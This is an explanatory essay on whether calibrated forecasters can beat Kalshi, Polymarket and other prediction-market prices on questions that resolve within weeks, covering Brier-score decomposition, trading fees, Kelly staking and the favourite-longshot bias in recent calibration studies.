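# Can calibrated forecasters beat prediction-market prices on questions that resolve within weeks?

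## What does it mean to beat a prediction-market price?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders, journalists and researchers commonly read the latest trading price as the probability of the event, so 70 cents becomes a 70% chance. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered such contracts on US elections since 1988. By 2026 public exchanges were handling billions of dollars a month, according to an overview in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus. Some individuals and forecasting organisations believe they can do better than these prices. Whether they can on questions that resolve within weeks depends partly on what "better" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three ways.

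### The contract and its price

Two real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, recur in the recent research. Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs on the Polygon blockchain, and its users trade from pseudonymous wallets. A third site, Manifold, uses play money. Its users write the questions and bet in mana, a currency they cannot convert to cash.

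Two traders fund each yes-or-no contract, and whoever is right collects the money. In the example in Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, one trader pays 70 cents for "Yes" on a product launch and another pays 30 cents for "No", so the winner collects $1. Traders, not the exchange, set the price. They post bids (the most they will pay) and asks (the least they will accept), and a trade happens when two orders meet. The displayed price may be one at which nobody can trade at that moment. Polymarket, for example, displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, it shows 37%, but a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller receives 34.

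The usual argument for reading a price as a probability is based on expected value. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a $1 contract on it is worth 80 cents on average, so anyone who knows this expects to gain by buying at 70 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think the event unlikely push it down. According to this argument, the resulting price reflects the balance of what traders know.

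Charles Manski objected that nobody had shown this formally. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), he considered traders who care only about expected winnings and have fixed budgets. Each stakes their whole budget on Yes if the price is below their own probability, and on No if it is above. The market then clears only when the price equals the share of traders who think Yes is underpriced. At a price of 75 cents, 75% of traders put the chance above 75%, but their average belief could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

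Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that most people do not bet everything they have whenever they disagree with a price. Suppose instead that traders have logarithmic utility, a form in which each extra dollar matters less the richer the trader already is. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* then buys *y*(*q* − *π*) / [*π*(1 − *π*)] contracts at price *π*, or sells if this number is negative. Demand rises linearly with belief, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if wealth and belief are correlated. Other attitudes to risk move the price away from the average, but when beliefs span about ten percentage points the gap is typically within one point, and it is widest at prices near $0 and $1.

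That is a fairly good defence of the price as a summary of what traders think, but it leaves open whether they are right. That depends on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so contracts priced at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. Le (2026) points out in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that reading prices as probabilities requires calibration. Real prices depart from it by an amount that varies with the subject and the time left, and a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing less than the market.

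### Prediction polls

The main alternative to a prediction market is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities instead of trading. A statistical procedure combines their forecasts into one, and the organisers score each person's accuracy once the outcome is known. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one forecaster submits 40% and another 10%. A plain average would be 25%, but organisers usually use a more elaborate method.

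In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) use one such method. They kept only the most recent fifth of the forecasts, since old ones miss later news, and gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy. Then they extremized the result, which means moving it away from 50%, because the average forecast of many cautious and partly informed people tends to be too moderate. Their formula turns a combined probability *p* into *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), so 70% becomes about 84%. A market has no step that extremizes the price, and a trader's influence on it depends on the money behind the order, whereas a poll's organisers choose how much weight each person gets.

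Metaculus is a public prediction poll where anyone can sign up and enter a probability. It publishes a combined "Community Prediction" that accounts for when people made their forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says that it is not a prediction market, although news stories often mention it beside Kalshi and Polymarket. Good Judgment is a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for past accuracy. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a research tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each season the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters and put them in teams together.

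### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly use the Brier score to compare polls, prices and individual forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the price is 70%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens, the price scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the forecaster scores 0.2² = 0.04.

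Many papers, including that of Dana and colleagues, use an older version of the score that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are the same size, so the score doubles and runs from 0 to 2.

| Outcome | Scale | Price at 70% | Forecaster at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Event happens | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Event does not happen | 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
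| Event does not happen | 0 to 2 | 0.98 | 1.28 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. A score of 0.2 is therefore mediocre on the first scale and rather good on the second, so comparing scores from different papers requires knowing which scale each one uses.

The table also shows that the bolder forecast gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it does not. Whether it does better on average depends on the true probability. If that is 80%, the forecaster scores 0.16 on average and the price 0.17. If it is 70%, the forecaster scores 0.22 and the price 0.21. They break even at 75%, halfway between the forecast and the price. The expected score is a fixed amount for the unpredictability of the event plus the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, so whoever is closer to the truth scores better in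 the long run. A forecaster's edge is how much closer they are than the price. A ten-point edge is large, but here it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, far less than the gain or loss from a single outcome.

### Lower error, added information, profit

In the most direct sense, a forecaster beats the price by earning a lower Brier score on the same questions, with both forecasts taken at the same time. Comparing scores on different questions means little, because a site that asks mostly easy questions will have an excellent average score. Timing matters as much, since a forecaster who answers on Thursday can use news that came out after Wednesday's price. Matched sets of questions can be hard to assemble. The overview in Asterisk covers thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, but too few of their questions overlapped with those on Manifold and Metaculus for a comparison.

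A forecaster may also beat the price by adding information to it. The test is whether some combination of the forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone. Dana and colleagues ran both tests on the same 113 questions. Traders' stated beliefs, combined as described above, scored 0.210 on the 0 to 2 scale against 0.227 for prices, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.15). The simple average of beliefs and prices also scored 0.210, but its advantage over prices was much more consistent across questions and was statistically significant (p = 0.004). So the beliefs contained information that the prices did not, even though the evidence that beliefs alone were more accurate was weak.

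The remaining sense of beating a price is making a profit after costs. A trader has to buy at the ask or sell at the bid, and usually pays a fee. Under a fee schedule from 2022, Kalshi charged 7% of *P*(1 − *P*) per contract on orders that matched immediately, where *P* is the price in dollars. That comes to $1.47 for 100 contracts at 70 cents. Polymarket used the same formula until 20 November 2026, and charged only the trader who accepted a waiting order. Its rates were 4% for politics, 7% for cryptocurrency and zero for geopolitics.

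A forecast can be more accurate than the price, and improve the price when averaged with it, yet still lose money. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents and the true probability is 71%. A forecaster who says 71% is more accurate than the price, and so is the average of the two. But 100 contracts cost $70 and pay $71 on average, so a $1.47 fee turns the expected gain of $1 into an expected loss of 47 cents. The gap between the bid and ask prices can also cause a loss, even without a fee. In Polymarket's example, a forecaster who correctly says 39% is closer to the truth than the displayed 37%, but loses an average of one cent per contract by buying at 40 cents or five cents by selling at 34.

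Now suppose the true probability is 80%, the forecaster says 95%, and the price is still 70 cents. The price has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 against 0.1825, because it is off by 10 points and the forecaster is off by 15. But buying 100 contracts still gains $10 on average, or $8.53 after the 2022 fee. A trade is profitable on average if the forecaster is right about which side of the price the true probability is on, and the gap between the two is large enough to cover costs. The average of the forecast and the price, 82.5%, is closer to the true probability than either.

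That last result follows from a general rule: the Brier score of the midpoint between a forecast and the price is the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. Averaging the price with a less accurate forecast therefore still improves on the price if the forecast's score is worse by less than half the squared gap. This makes forecasters useful if they often disagree with the market and score only slightly worse than it, while those who copy the price closely can add almost nothing, even if their scores are good.

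The effect of fees depends on a contract's price. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee on 100 contracts is 63 cents at a price of either 10 or 90 cents, which is 6.3% of the stake at 10 cents and 0.7% at 90. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* likewise finds, in a theoretical model, that after fees, people who back unlikely events lose a larger share of their money. In dollars, though, the fee is highest at a price of 50 cents, at $1.75 per 100 contracts. A trader who correctly judges that a contract is underpriced by two cents expects to keep $1.37 per 100 contracts after the fee at 10 or 90 cents, but only 25 cents at 50.

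Profit is also a noisier measure of skill than the Brier score. A Brier score on any one question cannot exceed 1 (or 2, on the other scale), while one large bet can make up most of a trader's gains or losses for a year, as Atanasov and colleagues note. The choice of measure also affects how people behave during an experiment. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a randomised comparison with more than 2,400 participants, ranked its traders on earnings and its poll forecasters on Brier scores, so the two groups had somewhat different goals.

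### Questions that resolve within weeks

A short-horizon question is one that resolves within about a month of the forecast, regardless of when the question opened. A market that has been open for a year therefore counts as short-horizon during its last month.

One reason the horizon matters is that a trade ties up money. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract certain to pay $1 in a year is then worth about 96 cents today, and one certain to pay in a month about 99.7 cents. The price of a distant contract can sit several points below the true probability because nobody finds it worthwhile to correct, and a forecaster who "beats" that price has found no mistake about the event. Over a few weeks this gap mostly disappears. Interest can shrink it further, and whirligigbear's *A quick survey of prediction market fees* reports that Kalshi pays interest on a customer's whole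 balance, including open positions.

Forecasters also get feedback sooner on questions that resolve within weeks. The questions in the study by Dana and colleagues stayed open for 102 days on average, and a forecaster who waits that long for each result has few chances in a year to notice and correct a bad habit. Month-long questions might give a dozen chances. They also make it easier to check a forecaster's claims, since a usable record builds up in months.

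By the last few weeks, however, much of the relevant news is already public. Candidates have declared, court dates are fixed, companies have issued guidance, and traders have read the same reports as everyone else. Insiders may hold what is still private, and the Asterisk overview suggests that on most short-term questions the right insiders probably have decisively better information than an outside forecaster. An outsider's advantage from careful reading should therefore be larger when the event is far off, and *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that polls had their biggest lead over the market at the beginning of long questions.

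## Why is good calibration not enough to beat the price?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give people almost no useful information. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York City, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Someone who announces a 33% chance every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not.

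### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both qualities. To separate them, put all the forecasts that state the same probability into one group, and count how often the events in that group happened. On the 0 to 1 scale,

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in its group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate *b*, the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions and is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

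Meteorologists often call the first two parts reliability and resolution, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses miscalibration and discrimination. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes discrimination as how much better the forecasts would score than the base rate after being corrected for miscalibration. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended the split from the Brier score to every strictly proper score, meaning any score that forecasters optimise on average only by stating what they believe.

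A forecaster who says 30% for each of 100 questions, 30 of which resolve "yes", has zero calibration error and zero discrimination, so the score is the uncertainty alone, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A market could price half of the same questions at 10 cents and half at 50 cents, with 5 in the first half and 25 in the second resolving "yes". Those prices are also calibrated, but each group's frequency is 20 points from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04 and the prices score 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

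The forecaster cannot make money here either. They can buy a contract that they value at 30 cents for 10, but it pays only 10 cents on average. Their 30% forecast is right across all the questions together but wrong in each half. A trader needs to be calibrated on the questions where they disagree with the price, which is much harder than being calibrated overall.

A price can have a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster without being calibrated. If the market puts the same two groups at 5 and 60 cents, it still scores 0.176. The forecaster scores worse than any price whose discrimination exceeds its calibration error. They would still make money trading against these distorted prices, gaining on average 5 cents on each contract they bought at 5 cents and 10 cents on each one they sold at 60.

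### How far ahead are markets?

Goel and colleagues measured both qualities for American football, where people forecast each game within days of kickoff. They compared two betting markets, Las Vegas and the exchange TradeSports, with two polls and two very simple models of the home team's chance of winning. One model gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, which is the historical rate. The other starts from 58% and adds half the difference between the home team's and the visitors' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team won 10 of its last 16 and the visitors won 6 of theirs, the model gives 58% + 12.5% = 70.5%.

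One poll used Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each week, the researchers asked 100 workers there for probabilities, at three cents apiece, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The other poll was the simple average of entries to Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes for accuracy.

| Method | Calibration error | Discrimination | Root mean squared error |
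|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mechanical Turk poll | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Always 58% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

All three columns are square roots, and the last is the square root of the Brier score. For Las Vegas, the Brier score is 0.02² − 0.17² + 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.215, and its square root is 0.46. A constant forecast of 58% matches Las Vegas on calibration but finishes last because it does not discriminate. The Mechanical Turk poll has the worst calibration of the six but still beats the constant forecast.

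Goel and colleagues found the markets' lead strikingly small. In predicting the final points difference, the win-loss model was only 3% worse than the markets and Probability Sports only 1% worse. In 19,633 baseball games, Las Vegas and a similar win-loss model both had an error of 0.49, against 0.50 for always giving the home team a 54% chance of winning. Because sports leagues try to arrange close contests, the researchers also looked at the opening weekends of 97 films. A model that used only screen counts and web search volume had an error 6% larger than that of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market.

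The comparison with the polls is limited because people entering the contest may have consulted the public Las Vegas odds, and because both polls covered far fewer games than the market data. Still, the result for the simple models is hard to dismiss, and it is a reason not to assume that a market price is far better than a decent forecast from elsewhere.

That does not mean anyone could have beaten Las Vegas. The researchers tried to improve on the market's predictions by correcting for which teams were playing and which side was the favourite, but this did not reduce the error at all. A lead in accuracy that hardly matters to someone who wants a forecast can also matter a great deal to a bettor. The win-loss model trails Las Vegas by about 0.009 on the Brier score, close to the value of a ten-percentage-point edge.

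### What an edge is worth

Let *t* be the true probability, *p* the price and *q* the forecast. The fixed part of the expected Brier score, *t*(1 − *t*), is the same for the forecast and the price. Subtracting one score from the other therefore leaves only the squared distances from the truth, and the forecaster's expected gain is

(*p* − *t*)² − (*q* − *t*)²

A forecaster who correctly says 55% when the price is 50 cents improves on the price's expected Brier score of 0.25 by 0.05² = 0.0025 per question, a 1% difference that is easy to overlook in a ranking. Yet each 50-cent contract pays 55 cents on average, so the forecaster expects a profit of 5 cents, or 10% of the stake, before costs. The Brier gain depends on the square of the edge, while the profit per contract depends on the edge itself. With a one-point edge, the forecaster gains only 0.0001 on the Brier score but still expects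 one cent per contract before costs.

Trading costs take a good part of a forecaster's advantage over the price. Under the fee schedule that took effect on 20 November 2026, Polymarket charges a trader who accepts a waiting order 1.25 cents on a 50-cent contract about elections, sports, finance or technology. The fee is 0.25 cents for economics, weather and most politics other than elections, and geopolitics remains free.

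The trader also has to decide how much to stake. Someone who puts all their money on every favourable bet will sooner or later lose everything. The Kelly rule, a standard answer to this problem, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and with it the long-run rate of growth. If a trader stakes a share *f* of their funds on Yes, a win multiplies the funds by 1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p* and a loss multiplies them by 1 − *f*. The expected logarithm is highest at

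*f* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In the example this is 0.05/0.5, or 10% of funds. The growth rate is 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.5% per bet, so the funds take about 140 bets to double. A fee of 1.25 cents removes a quarter of the profit on each contract, but it cuts the growth rate almost in half, to 0.28%, because the trader earns less per contract and also has to bet less.

Overconfidence reduces growth under this rule. Meister (2024) shows in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* that near the best stake, lost growth rises with the square of the error in the stake. Suppose the true probability is 55% and the forecaster says 60%. The rule then sets the stake at 20% of funds, and the growth rate falls to almost zero, even though every contract still earns 5 cents on average. The Brier gain is also zero, because the forecast and the price are equally far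 from the true probability.

Many bettors protect themselves by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this is the same as averaging one's own probability with the price and betting the full Kelly amount on the result. A forecaster who says 60% when the price is 50 cents and bets half the Kelly amount is betting as if they believed 55%, which is exactly right in this example.

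### When the better forecaster trades

As accurate traders grow richer, they have more influence on the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how much worse a market can predict than its best trader if everyone bets by the Kelly rule. The price then equals the wealth-weighted average belief, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, because the Kelly rule is equivalent to maximizing expected logarithmic utility.

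The theorem uses log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A 90% forecast has a log loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. A bet changes the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth by the price's log loss minus the bettor's. Their wealth is therefore multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. In the earlier example these factors are 1.1 and 0.9.

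Now multiply the factors over a long series of questions. A trader who starts with a share *w* of all the money ends with *w* × e^(*L* − *Lᵢ*), where *L* is the market's total log loss and *Lᵢ* the trader's. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + ln(1/*w*)

If the best trader starts with 1% of the money, the market's total log loss can exceed theirs by at most ln 100, about 4.6, regardless of the number of questions or their outcomes. The average gap per question is therefore at most about 0.046 over 100 questions and less than 0.0005 over 10,000.

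Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and bet 150 times on an event with a true chance of 50%. Each trader had a fixed belief about that chance, chosen at random between 0% and 100%. The price still closely tracked how often the event had happened so far, because money kept moving to the traders whose beliefs were near that frequency.

The theorem guarantees little over the short run. The forecaster with a steady five-point edge at a price of 50 cents beats the market by about 0.005 in log loss per question. At that pace, it would take some 920 questions to use up an allowance of 4.6. Their edge would start to shrink before then, because their growing wealth would pull the price towards their belief. Even so, a market's forecasts could be worse than its best trader's for years without contradicting the theorem.

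The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Traders pay no fees, take the price as given, and bet on one question after another, with no money entering or leaving the market. They all follow the Kelly rule; a good forecaster who doesn't may bet badly and end up with less influence on the price than their accuracy warrants. If a forecaster posts probabilities on Metaculus but never buys a contract, their share of the market's wealth is zero, and the theorem sets no limit on how much less accurate the price can be than their forecasts.

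### When someone else has to trade on the forecasts

The usual argument is that when forecasters publish but do not trade, other people will trade on their forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *prediction market faq* that prediction markets will either be accurate or let people get rich quickly. If the election forecaster Nate Silver puts the Democrats' chances at 90%, the market says 30%, and Silver is consistently more accurate than the market, then anyone can buy at 30 cents and triple their money on average. Their purchases raise the price to 90 cents.

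The argument holds only if several things are true at once. Traders have to notice that the forecaster is more accurate than the price and trust that this will continue. Trading on the difference has to earn more than it costs, and the traders need enough money, and permission to bet enough of it, to move the price all the way to the forecast.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion applies only to forecasts that traders can see. Even then, a forecaster can repeatedly beat the price at the moment of publication if traders copy each forecast five minutes after it appears. People who read the forecast later and hope to trade on it lose out. Moving the price all the way to the forecast also makes sense only if the forecaster has already accounted for everything the other traders know.

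The exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Alexander estimates that correcting its slight conservative lean would have taken about $85,000, so he made a few hundred dollars each election year and the lean remained. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race from the last month of the campaign. PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better), compared with 0.166 to 0.185 for four markets without such a cap and 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models.

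However, these scores all come from one event, which Donald Trump won, so the markets and models that gave him a higher chance scored better. The scores correspond to chances of roughly 53% on PredictIt, 57% to 59% on the other markets and 50% in the models. DL News reported on a study of 2024 election markets in which PredictIt did best instead, getting 93% of its markets right, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. But counting a market as right or wrong ignores the probability its price implied, and the result also depends on how many close contests each exchange listed. Neither comparison shows how much a cap on bets reduces accuracy.

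Crane and Strumpf's results for the House of Representatives are more telling. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, which drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's well-known public model scored 0.192 on these districts, compared with 0.241 for Kalshi's prices, and a trader who followed the model would have made a profit. Twenty-four results from one night are a small sample, but they fit what the argument implies for markets where there is little money to be made.

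Kalshi's fee averages 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract, by Le's calculation from the published formula, so it wipes out the profit from a one-cent mispricing but not from a five-cent one. Having money locked up until settlement matters little over a few weeks. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket contracts whose outcome was almost certain, such as one on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where "No" traded at around 96 cents for months. The implied discount for the wait averaged 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Correcting prices for this discount reduced their calibration error by 20% for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, but by only about 1% for those within 30 days.

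Some traders still care a lot about getting their money back quickly. On a question with several possible answers, exactly one "Yes" contract pays $1, so buying "Yes" on every answer for less than $1 in total guarantees a profit at settlement. Polymarket lets traders convert certain bundles of "No" contracts into cash immediately, but has no such tool for bundles of "Yes". *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) estimates that traders made $1.086 million through conversions and only $32,000 by holding complete bundles to settlement. In order books from April and May 2026, the remaining mispricings were mostly on the "Yes" side, where traders had to wait for settlement to profit from correcting them.

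Traders quickly notice prices that do not add up. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) covers 3,042 basketball markets and reports only seven cases during games in which a single market's own prices offered a riskless profit. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, though the data came in snapshots 3.6 to 5.5 seconds apart and may have missed shorter ones. A computer can detect such errors from a single reading of the order book, but identifying a forecaster who is better than the price requires collecting their forecasts, matching them with prices from the same moment and waiting for the results.

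When a forecaster says 55% and the price is 50 cents, it takes well over a thousand independent questions to distinguish the forecaster's edge from luck with much confidence. A single question raises or lowers the forecaster's score relative to the price by about 0.05, which is 20 times the average gain of 0.0025. A good reputation is a poor substitute for that long a record. In Crane and Strumpf's data, a trader who bet against Kalshi's prices using any of the leading poll-based models would have lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broken even on the Senate.

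The argument is therefore most convincing for large, obvious mispricings in busy markets. Alexander thought a trader could make $10,000 or more by correcting one on Kalshi or Polymarket, and he found none there. The argument gives much less reason to rule out an edge of a few points, particularly in a market with little money in it. A trader who hears of a forecaster with such an edge must either bet before the forecaster's record is long enough to justify the risk or leave the price as it is.

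## How accurate are prices in the last weeks before an event?

If prices are wrong in a consistent way, a forecaster can beat them without knowing anything about the events. Suppose contracts trading at 70 cents win 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% whenever the price is 70 cents would be more accurate than the market, and might also trade profitably. Researchers can now look for such patterns in hundreds of millions of trades.

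Prices get closer to the truth as an event approaches. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from up to ten days before each market closed. The average gap between price and outcome fell each day and dropped steeply on the last. But this gap would shrink even if every price were slightly too close to 50%, so detecting a consistent bias requires a different test.

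### Correcting a price

Le ran such a test on 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, using Kalshi as the main source and Polymarket as a comparison. The data run to the end of 2025. Le sorted the trades by subject and by the time left before the contract closed, and dropped prices below 5 cents or above 95. For each group, Le then fitted a curve that turns prices into the probabilities that best match the results:

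logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the price in dollars, *P* is the corrected probability, and the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The corrected odds are the odds implied by the price, raised to the power *b* and then multiplied by e^*a*.

If the intercept *a* is zero, a slope *b* of 1 leaves prices unchanged. A slope above 1 moves prices away from 50% and means the market was underconfident, so likely events happened more often than their prices implied and unlikely ones less often. A slope below 1 means prices were too extreme. The extremizing formula that Dana and colleagues applied to traders' stated beliefs is the same correction with a slope of 2 and an intercept of zero.

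Le's slopes for Kalshi, by time left before closing, include these:

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
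| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Sports prices are close to calibrated in the last week. Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days and too close to 50% before that. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every horizon, with a calibration slope of 1.83 from two days to a month before closing.

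A political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it closes has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives about 4.7, or a probability of about 83%. The same price becomes 71% for a sports contract two to seven days before closing and 65% for a weather contract three to six hours before closing.

Polymarket's political prices show a similar pattern, with slopes of 1.67 from a month to a week before closing and 2.08 from a week to two days before. One to two days before closing, however, the slope is only 1.20. In sports, Polymarket's slopes stay between 0.92 and 1.09 throughout the last month, excluding the final three hours, for which the timestamps are too imprecise to use.

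Political prices are poorly calibrated, but over all horizons together they have the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 on the 0 to 1 scale, while the others score between 0.156 and 0.185. They distinguish events that happen from events that don't well enough to outweigh a calibration error of 0.024. Removing that error would lower their score to 0.095, an improvement of a fifth. In the other five subjects the calibration error is 0.001 or less, so a forecaster would gain almost nothing by correcting prices in this way.

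### How reliable is the political slope?

The step from 70% to 83% uses only the slope, with the intercept set to zero. That is about right for politics on average, where the mean intercept is −0.006. But Le also split each subject and horizon by trade size, and in these smaller groups the political intercept is typically about 0.21 above or below zero, which would change 83% to 85% or 79%. The largest political intercept, about 0.5, would change it to 89% or 74%.

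A bigger problem is that millions of trades can depend on a handful of events. The same result settled every trade in a contract on the 2024 presidential election, and contracts on individual states tended to win or lose together. Le therefore also calculated standard errors by treating each event, with all its related contracts, as one unit. They were about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent, which is equivalent to dividing the number of independent trades by 2,500. Le's political data contain only 850 events, and about half of the variation in slopes between groups is estimation noise.

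The slope also depends on how much weight large trades get. Le's table weights each trade by its number of contracts. If every trade counts equally, the political slope from two days to a week out falls by 0.54, to about 1.29, and the estimated chance that a 70-cent contract pays out falls from 83% to 75%. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts have a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. Le could not confirm this difference on Polymarket, where it is not statistically clear once trades in the same market are grouped.

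Some of the change with horizon comes from comparing different contracts, since many markets open only days before they close. To avoid this, Le followed 2,859 contracts that traded in all four time periods. The political slopes were then 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 from a day to a week out, 1.34 from a week to a month out, and 1.63 more than a month out. At the slopes for the last month, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 74% to 76%.

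Slopes also vary widely within politics. Depending on the horizon, they range from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. A forecaster who applied a slope of 1.83 to the price of a contract on a cabinet appointment could easily make the price less accurate.

Bürgi and colleagues give another reason for caution. They recorded one price per contract per day and weighted each equally, regardless of how much money was traded. In their political data, the tendency of prices to be too close to 50% was weaker than in most other subjects and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Political prices in the last month are probably still somewhat too close to 50%, since the pattern appears on both exchanges and in Le's more careful checks, but a correction of about five points at 70 cents is easier to defend than one of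 13.

### Why prices end up too close to 50%

The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency for unlikely outcomes (longshots) to be priced too high and likely ones (favourites) too low. Economists have known about it in horse racing since the 1940s. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found it in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction market that has since closed. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87% of the time. For political events, the figures were 11% and 93%.

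All of these markets lasted about a month or more, and the bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained than when fewer did. Page and Clemen explain this by the cost of tying up money. If traders want a 5% return for waiting until a contract pays out, they will buy at 80 cents only if they put the event's chance above 84% (80 × 1.05). Betting against the event costs 20 cents, so they will do that only if they put the chance of it not happening above 21% (20 × 1.05), and the event's chance therefore below 79%.

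People who put the probability between 79% and 84% therefore stay out. Most of that range is above the price, so the market loses more buyers than sellers and the price drops. At 20 cents the reverse happens and the price rises. Traders want a larger return for a longer wait, which moves the price further towards 50%. Le's data show the same trend. The slope, averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 at more than a month out.

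But tied-up money cannot explain much of the bias in the last month. Even a trader who wants a 25% annual return needs less than 2% for a month, so they would buy at 80 cents if they put the chance above 81.5%. Gebele and Matthes' results on Polymarket also support this.

Page and Clemen suggested that exchanges could reduce the bias by paying interest on the money that traders commit. Intrade already paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its prices were still biased, possibly because successful traders can earn more by trading than from a bank's interest rate. A trader who earns 2% on each of five successive trades makes about 10%, and gives that up by leaving the money in one contract for a year.

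Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so few long markets have resolved since the change. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated it with language models as traders. The traders had the same information in markets lasting four days and two years. Without interest, the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and traders put 17% of their wealth into the market. With interest, they put in 62%, and about 83% of the loss in accuracy disappeared. Human traders may care less about returns and more about the excitement of a bet, so the simulation is better evidence that interest attracts money than that it would remove the bias on a real exchange.

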